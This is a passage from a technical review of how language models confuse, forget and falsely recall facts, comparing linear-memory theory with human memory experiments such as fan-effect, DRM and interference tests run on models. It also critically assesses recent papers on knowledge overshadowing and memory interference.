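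The keys of two people who never appear in the same text probably overlap because the people share features such as nationality and profession. If each person were a single feature, the two should be easy to keep apart. If 10 equally strong, perpendicular features describe each woman and eight of them are the same, their keys have an overlap of 0.8, however many dimensions the network has. Random directions in d dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 when d is 4,096, and half of those overlaps are negative. A competing fact with an overlap of 0.016 would need about 64 times as many mentions as the correct fact to outweigh it, although many small overlaps can add up as the number of facts grows.

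Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, call the two kinds of overlap incidental and structural. An incidental overlap might be marine biology and abstract algebra sharing dimensions only to save space, because they rarely come up together. The days of the week overlap structurally because their order matters, and separating them would lose that information.

Overlap between related concepts can improve a network's output. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. Related words formed clusters, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The overlap between "December" and "Christmas" helped the network recover either word, because passages containing one often contain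 the other. Training is unlikely to remove an overlap that helps more often than it harms. However, Prieto and colleagues note that the benefit becomes less reliable when new data do not follow the correlations in the training data. Similarly, overlap with Solheim could lead a model to say correctly that Solberg speaks Norwegian but wrongly that she comes from Tromsø.

The two kinds of overlap should leave different patterns of errors. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared small networks started from different random weights. When the inputs were correlated throughout, largely the same features overlapped in each network, and the overlaps in different networks had correlations of 0.80 to 0.92. When the inputs were uncorrelated, those correlations fell to 0.17 or 0.18. If related overlap causes most conflations, separately trained language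 models should tend to confuse the same people.

Researchers don't yet know how much superposition language models use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with individual MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which researchers had adopted because a concept may not correspond to a single neuron. The finding weakens the case for heavy superposition among MLP neurons, but two people with the same profession would share features even if every feature had its own neuron.

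### Why wrong answers are usually the right kind of thing

So far each key has stood for a whole question, but a question has a subject (Solberg) and a relation (birthplace). If the key is the sum of a subject vector s and a relation vector r, a linear memory returns

W(s + r) = Ws + Wr

The first part promotes everything the memory associates with Solberg, and the second promotes everything it associates with birthplaces.

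In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found a similar addition in Pythia-2.8b. Besides the relation heads, they found subject heads, which extract facts about the subject whatever the question. One such head promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is about his country. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the last position promote many answers of the right type, much as the relation heads do. Most of these components cannot answer the question alone, but the right answer gets the highest total because it is the one they all promote.

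Here is how the addition might work for Solberg's birthplace, with invented scores:

| Candidate | Subject signal | Relation signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| glaciology | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Tromsø | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| London | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The subject signal alone would give "glaciology" and the relation signal alone would give "London", but Bergen has the highest total. If Solberg were so obscure that her subject signal was a fifth as strong, Bergen's total would fall to 1.4 and the answer would be London, a category guess. If Solheim's fame raised the subject signal for Tromsø from 1.5 to 2.1, Tromsø would have the highest total, 3.1, and the error would be an intrusion. Both wrong answers are cities, so the type of answer is not enough to distinguish a category guess from an intrusion.

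Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model learns to use the relation before it learns to use the subject. For a stage of training, its predictions match the overall distribution of answers for the relation, whatever the subject. A large model may make similar predictions about people who rarely appear in its training data, but the proof covers only a single attention head and an artificial task.

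The evidence from Pythia is also limited. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda wrote a small set of prompts by hand and kept only those for which the model ranked the right answer in its top ten. Their results show how correct answers come to outrank others, so using the same addition to explain errors is an extrapolation.

### Forgetting without the passage of time

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) tested whether competition alone could cause forgetting. They used embedding models, which turn a sentence into a vector that reflects its meaning, and retrieved the stored sentence whose vector was closest to the query's. The system stored 1,000 facts over 30 simulated days, and a decay formula lowered the scores of older facts. They then fitted a curve to recall, proportional to t^(−b), where t is the age of a fact and a larger b means faster forgetting.

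With decay but no competitors, b was about 0.009, so a tenfold increase in age reduced recall by only 2%. Adding 10,000 other sentences raised b to 0.460, and the same increase in age then cut recall to about a third. In humans, b is around 0.5. But the researchers had searched over noise and decay settings, and they acknowledge that the match comes from a tuned region of those settings.

The effect of similarity was weaker. In a version with 64 dimensions, 40,000 sentences from the same articles as the targets gave a maximum b of 0.161, while 50,000 from other articles gave 0.132, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. With 256 dimensions or more, b stayed below 0.004.

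They also ran the DRM word lists without tuning anything to match human results. A word counted as remembered if it was similar enough to the list, and they set the threshold just high enough to reject all unrelated words. The system accepted 58.3% of the lures, the related words left off the lists, which is close to the human rate of about 55%. But the system's only record of the words it saw is their meanings, so the result may not apply well to a language model that can reread the list in its prompt.

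### The Price of Meaning

In March 2026 the same researchers tried to prove that any memory organised by meaning must make such errors. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, start from five axioms:

1. The memory gives each item a position in a space of meanings and retrieves items by a score that rises with their match to the query.
2. Only meaning helps to identify the right item.
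3. The memory makes the best use of a limited storage budget.
4. Items fill the space smoothly, so every neighbourhood around an item has some chance of containing others.
5. A lure lies close to a weighted average of the studied items.

Under the first and fourth axioms, every item has what the paper calls positive competitor mass, meaning that a new item always has some chance μ of landing in its neighbourhood. If Λ items arrive, the chance that none lands there is

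R = e^(−μΛ)

With μ = 1/1,000, retention falls to 37% after 1,000 arrivals and 0.7% after 5,000, and it approaches zero as the memory grows without limit. However, the formula counts an item as lost as soon as one neighbour arrives, and it puts no lower limit on μ. Barman and colleagues estimate that embeddings vary in about 10.6 dimensions locally. Halving the neighbourhood's radius would then cut μ by a factor of about 1,500. They state that the theorems show that such errors exist, not how common they are.

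To illustrate the theorem on lures, suppose that "bed", "rest" and "dream" score 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, and that "sleep" lies exactly at their average. Its score is then 0.75, so any threshold high enough to reject it also rejects "bed". If the lure is a distance δ from the average, the theorem guarantees its acceptance only when every studied word scores more than δ above the threshold.

The exact case cannot arise with cosine similarity, the usual measure for embeddings, because it scales every vector to the same length, and the average of different vectors of equal length is always shorter. The paper reports that all 24 lures were close enough for the weaker guarantee. But the vector database accepted only 14 of them (58.3%), so the guarantee cannot have applied to the other 10 at the threshold the researchers used.

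They ran tests on five memory systems:

| System | Effect of more neighbours | DRM lures accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Vector database | Gradual forgetting, b = 0.440 | 58.3% |
| Graph linking similar sentences | Gradual forgetting, b = 0.478 | 20.8% |
| Facts in Qwen2.5-7B's prompt | Near-perfect recall below 100 neighbours, near zero from 200 | 0% |
| Keyword search over files | No forgetting | 0% |
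| Facts in Qwen2.5-7B's weights | Accuracy falls from 1.000 to 0.113 | 0% |

Keyword search avoided the errors but agreed with a search by meaning on only 15.5% of queries. Making 500 embeddings perpendicular also removed the overlap but reduced the accuracy of finding related items to zero. Both results support the idea of a trade-off. A third test, which padded the embeddings with zeros, is harder to interpret. According to the paper's text, padding left b at about 0.31, but in its results table b is 0.831 before padding and 0.332 or 0.308 after.

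For parametric memory, the evidence comes from PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions. The researchers counted how many sentences from a Wikipedia sample resembled each question, and Qwen's accuracy fell as that number rose:

| Similar sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Under 50 | 1.000 |
| 50–200 | 0.257 |
| 200–500 | 0.170 |
| Over 1,000 | 0.113 |

The paper describes no control for popularity, although PopQA records how popular each subject is. Popularity could distort the result in either direction. Famous subjects may attract more similar sentences and be easier to answer, which would hide interference. Questions about minor footballers or politicians may also have many similar sentences, and a model could fail them because it has read too little about those people rather than because of interference. The paper also does not report how many questions fell into each group, so the perfect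 score may come from a handful of easy ones.

Accuracy alone also cannot show whether a neighbour's answer replaced the right one. The researchers counted 69% of the answers in a related test as right in category but wrong in the specifics. Both interference and guessing from the category would produce such answers.

All five authors list Sentra as their affiliation and declare financial interests in Dynamis Labs, whose public repository hosts the code for these experiments. They may therefore have a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI memory needs new designs, not just larger models.

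A full language model may not satisfy the axioms. It receives the exact spelling of a name, so it can separate Solberg from Solheim by spelling as well as by meaning. The first axiom assumes a single score in a fixed space, but a model reaches an answer through many layers, and attention can change what it retrieves. The third axiom requires training to make the best use of the available storage, which nobody has shown. People and places are also separate items, and some may have no close neighbours. The proof of forgetting needs a memory that keeps growing, but a model's weights stay fixed after training, and the same fact may appear many times during training.

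### Which of the six predictions follow

The predictions about similarity and strength follow from the linear memory, because a competitor's score is its count times its overlap. If Solberg's fact occurred 10 times and Solheim's once, the errors would reverse direction. Both predictions weaken as training removes cross-talk, so they should hold best for facts that a model has learned poorly or whose keys are nearly parallel. Overlap should also determine how far an edit to one fact spreads to others.

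Crowding follows in a milder form than in people. Suppose that each key is half subject and half relation, so that any two facts about Solberg have an overlap of 0.5. A query for her birthplace then gives Bergen a score of 1 and the answer from each of her other facts a score of 0.5, however many there are. None of them can overtake Bergen without added noise. But a language model turns scores into probabilities with softmax, which weights each answer by e raised to its score. If Solberg's own facts are the only candidates, Bergen's probability falls from 62% when she has two facts to 15% when she has ten. In ACT-R the right fact loses strength as the fan grows, while here its score stays the same and its probability falls because there are more candidates.

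The prediction about recombination follows from adding signals. The false statement "Solberg was born in Tromsø" combines a person and a birthplace that both appeared in training, so Tromsø receives the relation signal for birthplaces plus any signal from Solberg's overlap with people born there. A city that never appeared as a birthplace in training receives neither. A shared associate should raise the false pairing's score further if it increases the overlap.

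The prediction about order does not follow from the theory. A sum is the same whichever fact is added first, and the least-squares solution depends only on which facts are in the data and how often they occur. Order can matter when a network trains on one set of facts and then on another, but the outcome depends on how long each phase lasts and how large the updates are, which these formulas do not include.

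Source loss does not follow from the theory either, because the stored pairs contain a question and an answer but not the fact's source. If the key also included the source, a question that named the source would match the right fact better. Experiments would be needed to show whether training builds such keys.

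## Human memory tests run on language models

Researchers can test the predictions about order and source, which the theory of stored facts does not settle, by giving models the memory tests that psychologists designed for people. These tests also cover crowding and recombination. In almost all of them, the right answer stays in the prompt while the model responds.

### Streams of overwritten values

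In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) extended the AB-AC design from two responses per cue to hundreds. Their prompts list pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". The value for each category changes repeatedly, so "visual art" may go from Pollock to Basquiat to seascape. Updates to 46 categories appear in random order, except that no category appears twice in a row. The prompt then asks for the latest value in every category. In the largest test, with 400 values per category, the prompt lists 18,400 pairs.

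Every model's accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. At 400 values per category, the largest models still did fairly well, but all except one in the next size group had dropped to 0%. When there were few values, the wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category, usually from just before the last one. With more values, the wrong answers came from further back, and at the highest numbers the models increasingly gave values that had never appeared in the prompt.

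More values also make a longer prompt, and length alone might explain the decline. Wang and Sun therefore fixed the stream at 46 categories with 125 or 350 values each and changed only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right when it had to report two categories and under 5% right when it had to report all 46. The model had more answers to find and write out, but the prompt had not grown, so its length cannot explain the drop. Competition between similar values is not the obvious explanation either, because the stream held the same number of them throughout.

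People can discard earlier material when an experimenter tells them to. Wang and Sun tested this in models by inserting an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category. At 100 values, this raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and the wrong answers clustered around the values just before the instruction. Some models correctly stated that the answer would be at the end of the stream but still did no better at retrieving it. Accuracy improved much more when the researchers inserted a fake exchange, in which a user asked about the current values and got an invented reply, and then presented the remaining updates as a new task. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well with 150 values as it normally did with 30 to 45.

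*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes a component that learns to suppress outdated entries inside the model. In a transformer with 793,000 parameters, the component kept accuracy at 97% with about 10 competing values, while five alternatives stayed below 18%. Models in everyday use are thousands of times larger, so the result is only a proof of concept.

### First values and last values

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same kind of stream but asked about both the first and last values in each category. Questions about the last value measure proactive interference, as in the earlier study, and questions about the first value measure retroactive interference. Chattaraj and Raj tested 39 models with 3 to 300 values per category.

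On average, the models recalled first values with 96.0% accuracy at 50 values per category, 72.9% at 100 and 24.6% at 300. Accuracy for last values fell from 94% at the lightest load to 3% at the heaviest. To compare models, Chattaraj and Raj computed the area under each accuracy curve, for a maximum score of about 188. All 39 models scored higher on first values than on last ones, by an average of 69.5 points, but the gap varied widely. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 on first values and 22.0 on last ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 and 170.3. The Claude result casts doubt on Wang and Sun's earlier suggestion that poor resistance to old values is inherent in transformers.

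Some of the scores look wrong. GPT-5 and o1 share the top score for first values, although GPT-5 got 38% right at 300 values and o1 got 100%. Llama 3.2 3B supposedly got 0% right at 3 values and 76% at 300. Averages can also mislead, because with 200 or more values, a model's accuracy on last values tended to be either above 85% or below 5%, depending on the session. But a few wrong scores are unlikely to explain why the results go in the same direction in all 39 models.

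Chattaraj and Raj call this the reverse of the human pattern, in which new material interferes with memory of old material more than old interferes with new. In people, however, this difference depends on delay and disappears after about a day. The model answers straight after the stream, so the fairer comparison is with people tested immediately. The experiment has no equivalent of a test the following day, so it cannot show whether models lack the whole human pattern or only its first stage.

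The amount of earlier learning also matters. Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge that a lot of it can make proactive interference stronger than retroactive interference in people. At 300 values per category, each last value follows 299 others, whereas people in an AB-AC experiment usually learn two lists. The lightest condition, with three values per category, is the closest to the human one. In that condition, the models averaged 93.9% for first values and 94% for last values. A small difference could easily go unnoticed with scores that high, but there is no sign of a reversal.

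The layout of the stream may also favour first values. Chattaraj and Raj describe it as 46 initial pairs plus the updates. If the initial pairs all come at the beginning, the first values are together in one block, while the last values are scattered among other updates. Human experiments compare each group with people who learned only one list, but this experiment compares two questions about the same stream, and a general tendency to favour early text would produce the same gap. Chattaraj and Raj suspect such a tendency, since every later token can attend to the earliest ones, but they did not examine the models' attention.

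For long streams in a prompt, the results go against the prediction about order because older values interfered with recall of newer ones more than the reverse.

### Where the wrong values come from

Chattaraj and Raj also classified about 15,000 errors, this time from 54 models, including 15 that had completed only part of the test:

| Type of error | Questions about first values | Questions about last values |
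|---|---|---|
| No value | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| A value from a different category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| A value that was not in the stream | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Almost the right value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Only about 100 of the 15,000 errors were values from another category. Values from the right category but the wrong point in the stream were nearly 80 times as common. This suggests that a model reading a patient's log would be much more likely to report an outdated blood pressure than to report the heart rate instead.

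This test does not show that models rarely confuse neighbouring items, because its categories are far apart. The type of answer is enough to distinguish them, since a plunger is not a style of visual art. A much harder test would repeatedly update the addresses of two people like Solberg and Solheim, who have similar names and were both born in Norwegian cities. The table fits the prediction about similarity, because identical cues produced many intrusions and very different cues produced almost none. But it covers only those two extremes, and conflations come from cues in between.

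About half of the language models' errors were blanks, where the model gave no value, perhaps because each prompt asked for 46 answers at once. The true share may be higher, since Chattaraj and Raj discarded sessions in which they could extract answers for fewer than half of the categories. Counting only intrusions would miss much of the harm, as in Melton and Irwin's experiment.

Invented values became common at high loads in Wang and Sun's experiments but made up at most 0.9% of errors in the later study. The two studies' findings also differ on whether larger models resist old values better.

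### Adding facts that all stay true

In a stream of updates, each new value replaces the previous one, so the model has to track their order. Tests of the fan effect don't require this. A lawyer can be in the park in one sentence and in the church in another, and the model only has to recognise which pairs of person and place it has read.

Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) ran the first such test on language models in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*. They gave two open models, Mistral and SOLAR, a list of 26 sentences in the same arrangement as Anderson's, such as "The Nurse is in the Studio". They asked about pairs of a person and a place and measured the probabilities of the words "present" and "absent". For pairs not on the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability when the person appeared in more sentences. The number of sentences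 about the place had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. For pairs on the list, neither number made a significant difference.

These effects were small, and Roberts and colleagues say it is unclear whether they lead to actual errors. They also left out answers with probabilities below cut-offs they chose after seeing the results.

Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 study 32 sentences about people and locations, then tell the studied pairs from recombined ones. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% when each person and location appeared once to 91.5% when each appeared twice. A larger experiment used invented names for objects and locations so that the model could not rely on what it had learned in training. Each name appeared in 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 12 or 20 of the 980 studied pairs. The model then judged those pairs and 980 recombined ones, and the researchers repeated the procedure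 five times with new names.

Psychologists call accepting a studied item a hit and accepting an unstudied one a false alarm. As the fan increased from 1 to 20, GPT-4.1's hit rate went from 0.970 to 0.988, but its false alarm rate for recombined pairs went from 0.169 to 0.525. The false alarm rate began to rise at a fan of 3.

The model accepted nearly all the studied facts at every fan, and its errors consisted of accepting false pairings of familiar parts. This supports the prediction about recombination. The model showed no sign of forgetting, since it would have rejected more studied facts if it had lost track of them as they accumulated. The result also counts against the prediction about crowding, at least for recognition from a prompt, because extra facts did not make the right ones harder to recognise.

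Cao and colleagues suggest that the model may judge a pair by its total resemblance to everything it has studied, as "global matching" theories of human memory propose. Here is a simple version with invented numbers. Suppose that a studied fact adds 1 to a pair's familiarity if both parts match and 0.1 if one part matches. For a fan of f, the totals are:

- studied pair: 1 + 2(f − 1) × 0.1
- recombined pair: 2f × 0.1

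| Fan | Studied pair | Recombined pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

If the model accepts any pair that scores above 0.6, it judges both pairs correctly at a fan of 1 but wrongly accepts the recombined pair at a fan of 4. The studied pair always scores 0.8 higher than the recombined one, so the model would still choose correctly if it saw the two side by side.

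The researchers used GPT-4.1's probabilities to compute the natural logarithm of the odds that the model would call a pair old, which is zero when both answers are equally likely. As fan increased from 1 to 20, the average rose from 6.6 to 8.3 for studied pairs and from −4.7 to 0 for recombined pairs. ACT-R predicts a fall for studied pairs, because each cue's link weakens by ln 20, or about 3.0. Global matching correctly predicts a rise for both kinds of pair, but the simple sum above raises both by the same amount. In GPT-4.1, recombined pairs rose almost three times as much as studied pairs. Cao and colleagues have not yet fitted either theory to the data in detail.

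The result at the highest fan is also hard to interpret. The paper describes 20 objects and 20 locations at each level, which allow 400 pairs, and at a fan of 20 the model studies all 400. This leaves no unstudied pairs to use as false ones, so the false pairs must either have used names from other levels or included pairs the model had studied. The figure of 0.525 is therefore less reliable than the upward trend.

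Testing may also have added to the effect. GPT-4.1 answered all 1,960 questions in one growing conversation, and its false alarms rose from 0.127 in the first 280 questions to 0.649 in the last ones, again with no loss of hits. Each question about a false pair put that pair's names in the context again. An object with a fan of 20 would have come up in about 40 questions, and an object with a fan of 1 in about two, so by the end the first object had appeared in the context much more often than its fan suggests.

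Human data show the same trend on a smaller scale. In a 1983 experiment by Reder and Brian Ross, people's false alarm rate rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, while their hit rate did not consistently fall.

The second part of the prediction about recombination was that a model should accept a false pairing of two familiar parts more often than a pairing that includes a new part. This experiment could not test that because none of GPT-4.1's test pairs contained a new name.

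### Word lists with a missing word

The Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure tests whether someone who has studied a list of related words, such as "bed" and "rest", falsely recognizes a related word that was not on the list, such as "sleep". Language models make this error far less often than people do, and published results differ on whether they make it at all.

Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight lists of 15 words and then a test of 48 words. It recognised every studied word, but it also accepted 11.4% of the related words missing from the lists, compared with 5.3% of the other unstudied words. Each test included only eight of these missing words, so 11.4% is about one word per test. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B rejected all of these missing words.

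de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, put 12 lists in the first message of a conversation and asked about 168 words one at a time. They repeated the test with 30 versions of the prompt. The table sets the two studies side by side:

| Lists | Model | Related missing words accepted | Other unstudied words accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | GPT-4.1 | 11.4% | 5.3% |
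| 8 | Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B | 0% | Not given |
| 12 | Gemma 2 9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| 12 | Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| 12 | Llama 3.1 70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| 12 | Qwen2 7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| 12 | Qwen2 72B | 0% | 0% |

Gemma 2 9B gives the clearest evidence of a human-like false memory, because it accepted a fifth of the related words and none of the unrelated ones. Qwen2 7B accepted more of the related words, but it accepted unrelated words just as often, so it was bad at the task overall. For GPT-4.1, the difference between the rates for related and unrelated words is small, and the paper gives no margin of error for either.

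The two studies differ in their models, number of lists, prompt wording and choice of unrelated words, and neither varied these one at a time. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related models, but one accepted none of the related words and the other accepted 6.8%, which suggests that the lists or the wording matter as well as the model. Cao and colleagues used a single prompt for the word lists, written for GPT, and an error that appears with one prompt can easily be missed with another.

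The highest rate that similarity could explain is Gemma's 20.2%, well below the 70% that people reach with the lists de Langis and colleagues used. A model can check the test word against the exact words in its prompt. The same six models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, whereas people manage about seven. Exact checking may also explain why GPT-4.1 resisted "sleep" but accepted so many recombined pairs. "Sleep" appears nowhere in the lists, but both halves of a recombined pair appear in the prompt, and only their pairing is false.

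### Telling its own words from the user's

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can distinguish the user's words in a conversation from their own. They ran two experiments on six open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 and four versions of Gemma 3. In some trials, the model received a pair of related words and had to repeat the second. In others, it received only the first word and had to supply the second. The model also rated how closely the words were related, identified whether the second word had come from outside or from itself, and gave its confidence in that judgment.

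In the first experiment, the model judged the source of each word straight away, either in the same reply or a few turns later. All six models identified 100% of their own words, but a model that always claimed a word as its own would get the same score. The user's words were a better test, and results on them varied. Llama 3.3 identified 94.4% of them correctly when it did everything in one reply and 100% when the task took several turns. Gemma 3 12B identified only 47.9% correctly in the version with several turns.

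Many of these errors began when the model miscopied the user's word. Because it had written a different word, labeling that word as its own was partly justified. After correct copies, the estimated accuracy of source judgments was 90.9% for the weakest model and at least 95.2% for the others, except for one Gemma version that had no reliable estimate. Gemma 3 12B copied far more accurately when the task took several turns, but the accuracy of its source judgments after correct copies fell from 100% to 53.5%.

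The second experiment separated study from test. A model first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs. The user supplied the second word in half of the pairs, and the model supplied it in the rest. The model then judged where the second word of each pair had come from. The researchers ran 4,800 such conversations and, in half of them, told the model after each answer whether it was right.

| | User's words | Model's own words |
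|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 76.34% | 38.46% |
| Feedback | 56.50% | 56.68% |

The delay reversed the first result. Without feedback, the models attributed most of their own words to the user, so their score of 76.34% on the user's words is not evidence that they remembered those words well. A model that always answered "the user" would score 100% on the user's words and 0% on its own, for an average of 50%. The models averaged 57.4% without feedback and 56.6% with it. Feedback removed the bias towards the user but did not help the models tell the sources apart.

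Those averages also hide large differences between models. Ranjan and colleagues measured how well each model separated the two sources, on a scale where 0 means not at all. Without feedback, most models were close to 0, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. One of the Gemma models attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 conversations. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95 in the shorter test, meaning it could separate the sources to some extent but tended to give the wrong label. The models' average confidence was as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

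Copying errors cannot explain the decline, because even for the user's words that the models had copied correctly, accuracy was only 79.1% without feedback and 53.4% with it.

The "delay" in this experiment is further turns in the same conversation, not hours or days. The full conversation would show who wrote each word, so a model that can see all of it has not lost the source in the way a person does. The researchers used the software's default context length. If a conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs would have dropped out of the prompt and the model could only have guessed. Llama 3.3 did well with the same software, so truncation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

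People who do similar tasks also tend to credit their own words to someone else, though they score well above chance. They confuse the sources more often when the words are closely related, whereas relatedness made almost no difference to the models' source judgments.

These results support one part of the prediction about source loss, that models should misattribute what they have read or written. They don't show that the content survives when the source is lost, because the models never had to recall the words. They also can't show whether asking about the source helps, as it did with Lindsay and Johnson's eyewitnesses, because every test question was about the source.

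### Moses and Snoopy

A Moses illusion test checks whether a reader notices a wrong word in a question. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave this test to ChatGPT in January 2023 and to Vicuna, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Both models are long out of date, so the results are mainly of historical interest. One question asked in which Charles Schulz comic strip Snoopy is a black and white cat. Snoopy is a dog, and another version made him a mouse, which is less like a dog. The prompt told the models to answer "wrong" if they noticed the error.

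ChatGPT reported 13% of the errors that were close to the truth and 17% of the more distant ones. People also report fewer of the close errors, but ChatGPT's difference was no longer statistically significant once Cai and colleagues excluded questions that earlier papers had used as examples, which ChatGPT might have read in training. Vicuna reported about 2% of the errors of either kind. Both models missed more than four fifths of the errors, whether or not the wrong word was similar to the right one. They seem to have missed them mainly because they did not check the question at all, and similarity added little to the problem.

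### From the prompt to the weights

Unlike the other experiments, this old test depends on a fact learned in training. The prompt does not say that Snoopy is a dog, so a model can notice the error only if it already learned that he is. In the other experiments, the studied material is only in the prompt, where attention can return to the exact words. The weights hold no such record of a fact, and similar people may have overlapping keys there. If a model rejects "sleep" after reading a list of related words, that is little reason to expect it to keep Solberg's birthplace apart from Solheim's. In the study by Hu and colleagues, too, models made far fewer errors when the prompt contained the scientists' profiles.

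Results about order are the least likely to carry over from prompts to facts learned in training. Every token in a prompt has a position, which the model needs to answer a question about the first or last value. The weights contain no such record of the order in which facts were learned. If a model learns one address for Solberg early in training and another one later, we can't use the advantage of first values in a prompt to predict which address it will give.

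Recombination is more likely to carry over to facts learned in training, because the linear memory also favours false pairings of familiar parts, as would any system that adds up partial matches. But a model could use different components to add matches across a prompt and to add signals from its weights, so GPT-4.1's false alarms cannot show whether it would also accept a false statement about two people it knows from training.

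Experiments with real words do not fully isolate the effect of the prompt either. In another test, Roberts and colleagues gave six models lists of half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked whether other members were on the list. Mistral and SOLAR were less confident that a bird was absent if people rate it as typical, as they do a robin. Nothing in the prompt made a missing robin harder to rule out than a missing penguin, so the difference must have come from training. The other four models showed no significant effect. Invented names, like those in the larger fan experiment, avoid this problem, but they also remove the uneven exposure during training that may cause models to conflate real concepts.

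## Training models on facts chosen to compete

Researchers can create uneven exposure by writing the text that a model trains on. They then know which facts compete, how often each occurred and how much they have in common. The facts also end up in the model's weights, so these experiments test parametric memory directly.

### Overshadowing, from an observation to a law

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues began by looking for overshadowing, where a frequent fact displaces a rarer one, in OLMo, an already trained model whose training text is public, so they could count mentions. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo's list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. But with no mentions of female AI scientists, there was no rarer fact to displace, so missing training data explains this answer at least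 as well as overshadowing does.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, made the idea measurable. They start with two groups of statements that share most of their wording. The m statements in the frequent group all lead to answer A, and the n statements in the rare group lead to answer B. Only a few distinguishing tokens show which group a statement belongs to. Two numbers describe the competition:

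- relative popularity: P = m / n
- relative length: L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) / distinguishing tokens

Two rates describe the outcome. The recall rate, RR, is the probability that the model gives A when the distinguishing tokens come from the frequent group, so that A is right. The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability that it gives A when they come from the rare group, so that A is wrong. The relative hallucination rate is

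R = HR / RR

Their example is the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completed with "Kim Jong Un". The distinguishing word is "singer", which counts as one token. The other six words would be the same in a prompt about a politician, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. Suppose a model answers "Kim Jong Un" to 90% of prompts about a famous politician and 45% of those about a famous singer. Then R = 0.5. If R were 1, replacing "politician" with "singer" would not change how often the model gives that answer.

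To control P and L exactly, Zhang and colleagues built their statements from random tokens. A set with P = 5 has five statements in the frequent group and one in the rare group. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100 and the size of the model from 160 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), changing one at a time. R rose in a straight line against the logarithm of each:

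R(P) = α log(P / P_c)
R(L) = β log(L / L_c)
R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

S is the number of parameters. The constants α, β and γ set how steep each line is, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the points where the lines reach zero.

A straight line of this kind cannot continue forever. If R is 0.4 at P = 5 and 0.6 at P = 50, the law adds 0.2 for each tenfold increase in P, so R reaches 1.2 at P = 50,000. That would mean the model gives the frequent answer more readily where it is wrong than where it is right. In the random-string results from 2024, the line flattens much earlier. The rate for the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters was 38.9% at 10:1, 80.3% at 25:1, 94.7% at 50:1 and 99.5% at 100:1. Each doubling of the imbalance added about 31 percentage points at first, then 14, then 5.

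To test whether the lines also hold for ordinary English, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained existing models further) on invented facts about the times and places of events, people's genders, the order of events and similar matters. One task set many phrasings of "8 is less than 11" against a few of "9.8 is greater than 9.11". The lines fitted to random tokens predicted R with an average relative error of 8.0%, so if the true rate were 50%, a typical prediction would be 46% or 54%. That is close for such different text, but popularity and size cannot be the only things that affect the rate. In the 2024 experiments, at the same 10:1 imbalance, Llama-2 7B had a rate of 45.7% for questions about times and 72.7% for questions containing "not".

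It is also unclear whether the random-token runs trained models from scratch. The 2025 paper describes them that way, but its appendix on training covers only fine-tuning, with the same settings as in 2024, when the researchers wrote that they lacked the computing resources to pre-train a large model. The text gives the amount of data as 19.6 million tokens, while a table gives 1.96 million. If the models did start from pre-trained weights, the runs show how new facts compete within a model that has already learned a great deal, rather than how facts compete during its original training.

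### What the ratio R leaves out

R does not measure how often the model answers the rare prompts correctly. A model with RR = 0.9 and HR = 0.45 may well answer them correctly the other 55% of the time. A model with RR = 0.2 and HR = 0.1 also has an R of 0.5, but has learned very little about either group.

A high R might also mean that the model has not learned the rare statement. Its best guess from the shared wording would then be A, because most statements with that wording end in A. The design partly rules this out. Each set contains one rare statement whatever the value of P, so the model trains on it as often at 2:1 as at 100:1. If too little training on the rare statement were the only problem, adding frequent statements should make little difference.

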